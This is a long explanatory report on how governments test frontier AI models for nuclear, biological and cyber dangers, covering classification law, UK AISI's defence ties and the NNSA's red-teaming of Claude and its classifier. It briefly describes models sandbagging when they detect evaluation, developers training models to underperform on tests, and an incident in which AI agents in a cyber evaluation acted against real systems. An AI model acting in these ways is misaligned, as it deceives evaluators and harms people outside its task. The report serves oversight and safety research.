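# Classified national-security testing of frontier AI models

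## What is tested, what is secret, and who holds the knowledge

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have each set up a civilian government institute that tests such models, often before the developer releases them. These are the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For national security, they test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or break into computer systems. Much of the expert knowledge about those dangers belongs to defence, nuclear and intelligence agencies, so part of the testing is classified, and the government restricts the questions, the answers and sometimes the scores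 to people with clearance. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, in this case whether it can help cause serious harm. Evaluators start by identifying how that harm could come about. For cyber attacks, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute's staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, to identify scenarios in which AI could do significant damage. They then ask which abilities a model would need in each scenario, and how much expertise a person would need to draw out those abilities. Secret knowledge probably helps most at this stage, because people who have built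 weapons or watched real attackers know at which steps most attempts fail. Testing a model on an easy step reveals little about the danger it poses, however precise the result.

The testers next turn each ability into tasks. UK AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by the time it published its agenda, with tasks that rise in difficulty to about the level of a professional. Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. The same model may fail a task when given only a bare question but pass with a better prompt, software tools or some extra training. Automated tests often fail to show the model's best performance, so UK AISI also has mixed teams of cyber and AI specialists probe the model by hand and record how little human help it needs to finish a task. This work overlaps with red-teaming, in which experts act as an attacker or misuser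 would.

A raw score means little without a comparison. Testers can compare a model's score with that of experts. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Testers can also measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with other tools. To do this, they compare a group using the model with a control group of similar people using only the internet. In a hypothetical trial where 30 in 100 people succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model may outperform experts on written questions and still give a novice little uplift if the novice lacks practical laboratory skills.

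Last, someone compares the result with a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Test scores don't determine what that level should be. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, urged the US government to set clear thresholds for nuclear information, because informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but leave smaller ones without a process.

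Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and companies also put filters around them. A refusal shows testers how the model behaves, but not what a user could get from it after bypassing the safeguards. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with refusals and filters weakened or removed. Developers frequently provide CAISI with such versions, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) gives the purpose as a better understanding of the models' "unmitigated capabilities". Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that an evaluator can compare the reduced-safeguard and commercial versions to measure how much the safeguards achieve. They also recognize that companies guard the reduced-safeguard versions closely because a leak would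 give strangers a model without refusals.

UK AISI also tests models with their safeguards in place. It sends them requests for criminal help, and another model grades each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The results measure compliance and should not be read as a measure of ability. Removing the safeguards doesn't completely settle the question of ability either, because a model might detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform, which UK AISI's researchers are studying under the name sandbagging. A low score is firm evidence that the testers could not get the model to do the task, but weaker evidence that nobody could.

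### What the law keeps secret

Most American secrets begin as ordinary information that an official decides to protect. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, sets the rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence sources, cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Britain has its own scale.

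To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that information. The need to know matters a good deal for AI testing because a Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle a biologist to see warhead designs, and a cleared software engineer may see only what the test requires.

Nuclear weapons information comes under a different law. A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website says the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to establish a programme for restricting information. The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that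 material to produce energy, except for what the government has since declassified or moved to another category. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Zhang and Henderson, it is secret from the moment it exists, whether it comes from a weapons laboratory or from a student.

In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland combined interviews and public facts into an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing it. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that nobody had disclosed those concepts together before. Zhang and Henderson, who cite both cases, think courts could treat an AI model's output in the same way.

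The doctrine's reach is less certain than its name suggests. The *Progressive* order was a preliminary injunction and does not bind other courts. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to presume such a ban on publication unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Energy Department's own regulations also limit the doctrine. Under the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information within the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until the department's director of classification rules on it. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it as Restricted Data, and must do so in writing.

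Even so, a private company cannot lawfully write and mark a full nuclear weapons exam on its own. The questions that would distinguish a dangerous model from a well-read one concern detailed designs, the behaviour of materials inside a nuclear explosion and the critical steps in making fissile material, all of which the regulations presume to be Restricted Data. An answer key would contain that data, and anyone who writes one has to protect it at the highest classification level it might warrant and submit it for review. Choosing questions that look harmless does not fully avoid the problem, because officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items.

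Marking a model's answers is harder still, because it takes someone who knows the true answers. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, since the confirmation can do more damage than the original text. The same objection would apply to a weapons designer who marked a model's answers for a company in his spare time. Company staff can do this work only inside the government's system, as cleared contractors.

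A company can still test a model on the surrounding science. The regulations presume that basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors (though not uranium enrichment), generic weapons effects and the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium are unclassified. Questions on these subjects can show whether a model knows roughly what a nuclear engineer is taught, but not whether it can supply the classified information.

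Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The nuclear regulations presume that basic sciences, including biology and medicine, are unclassified, and the executive order forbids officials to classify basic research with no clear relation to national security. University results mostly fall outside the order because the government does not own them. Officials can classify what the government's own programmes and intelligence services have learned about biological weapons. But a great deal of relevant knowledge is in journals and textbooks, and the hazard comes from picking out the right pieces, putting them in order and correcting the mistakes, which a language model could plausibly help someone do.

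A company may therefore write its own biology test and hire its own virologists to mark it. Private bodies already write tests on weapons subjects. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, though those prompts test whether a model gives harmful replies, not how capable it is. A good biology test is dangerous to publish, whether or not it is lawful, because a well-chosen list of questions with correct answers comes close to a manual. This is probably why UK AISI leaves its work on "dual-use science" out of its public agenda.

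Cyber knowledge falls between the nuclear and biological cases. Most attack techniques are public, and companies employ many people who know them. But an agency may keep secret an unpatched flaw in widely used software or what it has learned about a foreign hacking group.

### Who holds the expertise

The people who know how to test models and the people who know the secrets mostly work in different organisations. CAISI and UK AISI have AI engineers and agreements with developers. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI. Older agencies have the weapons scientists and the intelligence. They include Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and two American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, and the National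 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. An NNSA official called her agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for nuclear evaluations in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a report on the agency's tests of the model Claude. CAISI brings the American agencies together in the TRAINS Taskforce, which had participants from more than ten of them by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

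| Body | Country | What its people know | What they may lawfully see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | United States | How to measure AI models | Unreleased and reduced-safeguard models, by agreement with developers; classified information if cleared and with a need to know |
| NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories | United States | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Restricted Data, as their work requires |
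| NSA | United States | Codes, foreign intelligence, cyber attack and defence | Intelligence and cryptologic secrets; Restricted Data only with separate authorisation |
| UK AISI | Britain | How to measure AI models, with specialists in cyber security and biology | Models, by agreement with developers; British secrets if cleared; American secrets only if the United States releases them |
| Dstl | Britain | Defence science, including chemical and biological weapons | British defence secrets, as their work requires |
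| NCSC | Britain | Cyber threats to Britain | British intelligence on those threats |
| AI developers | Mostly United States | How they built and trained the model | Their own model in full; classified information only through cleared staff |

### The problem of two secrets

An agency with the right questions cannot show them to the company, and a company with the model does not want to hand it over. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *M* be the model's owner and *E* the evaluator. *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner; *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> are the corresponding sets with the roles exchanged. The problem is mutual when both overlaps contain something:

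*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

The overlap of *P*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> contains the reduced-safeguard model and, for some tests, the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. The company wants assurance from the agency that the testers stay within agreed limits and protect what they receive. The simplest way to give that assurance is to let the company watch the tests, but then it also sees the questions, which it doesn't need for their own sake.

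Evaluators who hold no state secrets also hide their questions. A developer that has seen a test can train on it, on purpose or by accident, and the score then no longer measures what it should. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also train its model to underperform on the particular tasks in a dangerous-capability test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test. They also take seriously an argument for telling developers how their models will be tested. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model would give evaluators much of the same benefit without the loss of independence. This debate hardly applies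 to Restricted Data, because the law already determines who may see the questions.

One option is a trusted intermediary that can see both the agency's secrets and the company's model. CAISI and UK AISI come close to that role, but an intermediary needs clearances from the government and consent from the company, so using one partly solves the problem and partly shifts it to getting that access. Technical arrangements are another option.

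The agency can run a copy of the model inside a classified computer system. Cleared experts may then ask anything, and the company sees none of it. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and by August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA had spent over a year on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company has to let its most valuable property run on somebody else's secure network, and the agency needs enough AI chips inside that network. The developer's engineers, who often know best how to draw out the model's performance, cannot help unless they have clearances. The copy also goes out of date when the company updates the model.

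It is easier to leave the model where it is and send unclassified stand-in questions to the company's online service. Anthropic did something similar when it validated a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA had to keep information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test cases from example prompts that the NNSA supplied. With this method, the questions reach the company's computers in readable form. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain such data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify the promise. The larger drawback is that the test measures performance on the stand-ins, and only cleared people who can see both sets of questions can judge how well that predicts performance on the real ones.

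Sealed computing is meant to protect both the company's model weights and the evaluator's test questions. The test runs in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint, uploads its own secret and approves the code. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the result. This protection depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding.

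In 2024 the privacy-software organisation OpenMined tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the material was in place, but that the model was GPT-2, which was old and public, and the biology questions were also public. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test as a small-scale pilot. In 2026 Trask and colleagues went further by running a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single enclave chip against MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed.

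They reported that the method needed under 5% more computing and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. The protection was also weaker than the design is meant to provide. The evaluators knowingly accepted that they could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the fingerprint, so a method meant to reduce the need for trust still relied heavily on trusting one company. The largest models would need many such chips working together.

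Neither trial used classified questions. Both ran fixed sets of prompts, which work well in a script that the two sides approve in advance. It is much harder to do expert probing on a sealed machine, because a weapons scientist chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

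## Britain's testing institute and its ties to defence and intelligence, 2023 to 2026

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), published in September after eleven weeks of hiring, put the team's combined experience at more than 50 years. By then Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models. Hogarth wanted a neutral body to run the tests so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

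### Security officials on the board

Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board were senior national security officials. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and Alex van Someren was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four members were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a senior doctor, and one of the prime minister's representatives for the coming AI summit. Hogarth said the board had this mix because several risks from frontier systems touch on national security.

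Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at that summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board the following May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then.

A seat on an advisory board is a fairly weak link. It gave the testers a way to reach the head of GCHQ and presumably gave GCHQ an early view of their findings. It does not show that intelligence officers wrote test questions or that the people running the tests received secret reports.

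There is better evidence that the institute receives information about threats. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that its partnerships with the NCSC, Dstl and the wider national security community give it "deep insight into existing threats". The institute also shares information with government. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, describes exercises and briefings that the institute ran with national security partners and other parts of government to help them plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis.

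The institute has also hired from the intelligence agencies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had roughly 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and described them as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Adam Beaumont, the interim director at the time, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ. The newspaper gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the staff came from the intelligence agencies.

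Some of the institute's staff probably hold security clearances and can see classified material, but this is an inference. Hogarth's 2023 report contains nothing about clearances. However, staff would find it hard to discuss live threats with the NCSC or plan for crises with the security agencies without them, and a senior GCHQ official would already have held one. It is much less certain how many staff can see classified material, or how often they use it when they test a model.

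### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee.

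The three documents largely repeat one another but differ on Dstl. According to the press release, the institute "will also partner" with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI. In the letter, Kyle (2025) used the present tense, writing that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. Such capabilities can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, a model that can help plan the synthesis of a drug can also help with a nerve agent. The letter is the best evidence that the two bodies were already working together by February 2025, and that their work concerned science rather than military uses of AI in general. Since Dstl employs specialists in chemical and biological weapons, the joint work probably concerns those weapons, though Kyle did not say so explicitly. He gave no start date and described no particular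 test.

Kyle presented the change as mainly one of name. He promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and said in his statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the institute had focused on security from the start.

The early record mostly supports them. Hogarth's first report opened with cyber attacks and biology, and three of his seven board members worked in national security. But the taskforce also had wider interests. In 2023 it brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help steer technology, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. After the renaming, the institute's agenda of May 2025 still included research on how AI might manipulate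 people and how society would cope with its spread. Kyle himself told Parliament that risks could come from the models as well as from people misusing them.

The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. He told Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise every model, whatever its country of origin. The institute followed this instruction in July 2026, when it and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

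### Who does what

Dstl's part is the scientific work described in Kyle's letter. The institute's other three partners deal with cyber security and crime.

Besides helping to identify attack scenarios, the NCSC has worked with the institute on problems that have little to do with classified tests. According to the AI Security Institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, the two bodies examined in September 2025 whether methods for reporting software flaws could also be used to report weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards. In 2026 they shared work on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

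The NCSC also helped the institute after one of its tests went wrong. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Its testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against live systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the NCSC with supporting this work, which allowed most testing to resume by the start of October. The NCSC's support is the most concrete public example of an intelligence body helping the institute, and it concerned the safety of the test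 environment rather than the content of the tests.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has the least distinct role of the four. The institute's agenda lists it among the parts of government with expertise in AI and cyber risks, and gives it and the NCSC a part in working out how AI could cause serious harm through cyber attacks. Kyle's letter and statement list it as a partner but give it no task of its own.

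Much more is public about the work with the Home Office. The Home Office, the police and security partners help the institute's criminal misuse team draw up threat models, which describe how a particular kind of criminal could plausibly use AI. The team looks for crimes in which a frontier model would help a person substantially more than the internet or the dark web could. One early priority was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Government partners also helped the institute put together a set of criminal requests to test whether models comply. The institute acknowledges that those tests covered only text and a single exchange, whereas a real fraudster could keep arguing with the model. The institute's results are meant partly to help the police decide where to assign staff.

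The division of labour is sensible because each partner works on the harms it already deals with. In October 2026 the government also gave the institute and the NCSC the task of working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this is because such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

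### What the institute publishes and what it keeps back

The institute publishes a good deal for a body with defence and intelligence partners. It has released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source, and other governments' institutes now use it. It has reported on the cyber abilities of models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, on methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform, and on how well chatbots persuade people. It also disclosed its August incident and later published an investigation into why the model involved behaved as it did.

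The institute published its first public overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after two years of testing that covered more than 30 models. Officials were already using its findings before then. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings feed into its day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

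The institute writes in its research agenda that "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because its work is sensitive. The area missing from the agenda, dual-use science, is the one in which the institute works with Dstl. The New York Times reported that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

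"Sensitive" is broader than "classified". It can cover British state secrets, instructions that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, or a company's confidential details about an unreleased model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the omissions how much of the testing is legally classified.

Public detail varies by subject. A reader can find out how a named model performed in a simulated cyber attack, but the two chemical and biological posts that the institute published in October 2026 are about specialised software instead. They examine whether removing dangerous data from the training of protein models works as a safeguard, and whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools from published papers. There are good reasons to keep test questions on weapons private, but doing so prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions were good or whether the withheld results were more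 worrying than the published ones.

The institute sometimes makes serious warnings public quickly. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to release it that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

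### The objection to the defence partnership

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the partnership with Dstl soon after the renaming. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had led the taskforce's cyber security work with the firm Trail of Bits, according to Hogarth's 2023 report.

Khlaaf (2025) saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that such use itself endangers national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that an institute working in the name of security would examine these systems superficially and declare them fit before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships to assess them by the standards engineers apply to safety-critical systems, whose failure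 can kill people.

The government's position was that the institute's work would not change. Kyle said this in the announcement to which Khlaaf was responding, before she made her argument. On her first point, the documents support the government. They describe Dstl and the institute as assessing models' dangerous capabilities, which is different from certifying models for the armed forces. Still, the government has since moved towards using these models for security. By October 2026 it had run two pilots of frontier AI in its own cyber defence, which helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and it planned to extend them. This is civilian defensive work, but it raises Khlaaf's question of who checks the models before they are used.

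Her point about industry is harder to answer. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. It quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how its model Claude could help government agencies. Hogarth dealt with his personal conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic after joining the government, but the institute still has a conflict because it needs the companies' goodwill to get any access to their models.

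### Money, powers and access in 2026

In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This brought it closer to the centre of government without placing it under an intelligence agency or the Ministry of Defence. By September de Zoete was its director.

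The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, has much less money. The New York Times reported £360 million in government funding for the British institute, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The newspaper did not say what period the British figure covers, so the two are not directly comparable, but it also described the British institute as larger and better funded. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes.

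The British institute's 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind also provides for joint publications, and Beaumont's review of that year mentions closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their agreements with the government. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with the institute on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards, and the institute signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June.

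Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that, despite these arrangements, the institute cannot legally compel a developer to hand over a model, and that only legislation could change this. The institute also receives no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI Security Institute staff write that they are not seeking to impose requirements on developers, only to contribute to shared standards.

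At first, goodwill and expertise were enough to get the institute access to new models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol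 and GPT-6 Luna.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The American review of Mythos in April must therefore have been quick, unless the policy was looser than he suggested. Britain's close intelligence relationship with the United States did not protect the institute's access.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

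He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures he announced that day covered protecting essential services and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They did not give the institute a right to see models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute depended less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted testers and do more research on verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. This work would be useful, but it could not replace early access, because a government that first sees a dangerous model on release day has no time to prepare.

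## Nuclear tests of Claude, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic and the NNSA ran the first publicly known test of a frontier model in a Top Secret computer system. From April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed successive Claude models in a classified Amazon cloud to test whether the models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Their findings are secret. The work also produced a classifier that checks users' conversations for signs of weapons development, and Anthropic has published some figures on how well it performs.

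### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

The testers began with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government systems. When Axios first reported the work in November 2024, it was a pilot due to end in February 2025. It seems to have continued in some form, because Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude for a year and that the two organisations were still working on evaluations. Anthropic did not name the later models.

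The start date is slightly uncertain. Anthropic usually gives April 2024, but the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with that model on its abilities and tests, dates the company's formal partnership with the NNSA from February 2024. Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and had a model running in the classified system by April.

Anthropic said in November 2024 that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. By February 2025 it was stating as fact that it was the first frontier developer to have a model evaluated in such an environment with the NNSA. Outsiders have no good way to check, since an intelligence agency might have done the same thing earlier without announcing it.

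Anthropic said in 2025 that the testers were to determine how language models might add to national security risks in the nuclear field and how the models might help address those risks. Nearly all the public information concerns the risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that national security required testing whether AI could generate outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

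Claude did not learn any secrets from running inside the classified system, because a model's weights change only during training, and Anthropic has described the work as evaluation.

It is less clear whether the testers could include Restricted Data, the legally secret information about nuclear weapons, in their prompts. Restricted Data is a category separate from classification levels such as Top Secret, so a computer system approved for Top Secret information is not automatically approved for Restricted Data. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process Secret-level Restricted Data, also in collaboration with Amazon. The tests of Claude began two years earlier, so either they ran under some narrower approval or the testers kept Restricted Data out of the cloud. If they kept it out, they could not have asked their most revealing questions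 in full.

According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", in order to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic's engineers may therefore know roughly how a model did without knowing which questions it answered well enough to cause concern. The company does not publish those metrics. In 2024 it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but this would not have made the results public.

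Outsiders therefore don't know how many questions the NNSA asked, what standard it used, or whether Claude's answers were better than a search engine's. They also don't know whether the NNSA had access to a version of Claude with reduced safeguards. Axios described the purpose as making sure that Claude "wasn't sharing" dangerous information. A model with its usual safeguards can pass that test by refusing, even if it could provide the information without them.

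The Energy Department's laboratories also evaluated Claude's usefulness. In February 2025 Anthropic joined the department's "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where scientists from several national laboratories were to try Claude 3.7 Sonnet on research problems in their fields, with tasks including generating hypotheses, planning experiments and writing code. Anthropic presented the event as an extension of its security work with the NNSA. By then the department was both an examiner and a possible user of Claude, a dual role that caused trouble a year later.

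### From secret findings to a classifier

The secret test results were of limited use to Anthropic because it could not read them. The company needed something it could build into its product, and the NNSA had to supply it without revealing what makes an answer dangerous. Anthropic called this the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work.

The NNSA first drew on its red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, features that help distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's staff could use it to build software but could not publish it. The NNSA probably kept it controlled because someone who had the list could word questions to avoid the indicators.

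Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier, which Anthropic compares to an email spam filter. It is fast enough to label a conversation while it is happening.

Anthropic needed test prompts to check whether the labels were right. Neither side could share its real prompts, so Anthropic expanded the NNSA's examples into a larger set of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless, each with an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300.

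Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. A company without its own weapons experts needs this check because it could easily mistake a textbook question for a dangerous one if it contains alarming words, or miss a dangerous question written in plain language. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

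The method gives a product some of the benefit of secret knowledge without disclosing the secrets. Because the list of signs had to stay unclassified, the classifier can learn to recognize a worrying conversation but not to judge whether the information in it is correct. A conversation with none of the listed signs could still reach something sensitive, and the classifier would have no particular basis for flagging it.

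The test is also somewhat circular, because the NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples behind the test prompts and checked the labels. A high score therefore shows that Anthropic reproduced the NNSA's judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the NNSA thought of every way a person might ask for help.

### What the published figures can show

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, reporting 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. The classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic did not say how many prompts were harmless, but its percentages are enough to work this out.

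Let *h* be the share of prompts that were harmful. The classifier was right on 94.8% of those and on all the others, so:

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

This gives *h* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 0.73. Roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful and 27% harmless. A set of 316 prompts, for example, would match both FedScoop's "more than 300" and all of Anthropic's percentages:

| | Flagged as concerning | Passed as harmless | Total |
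|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

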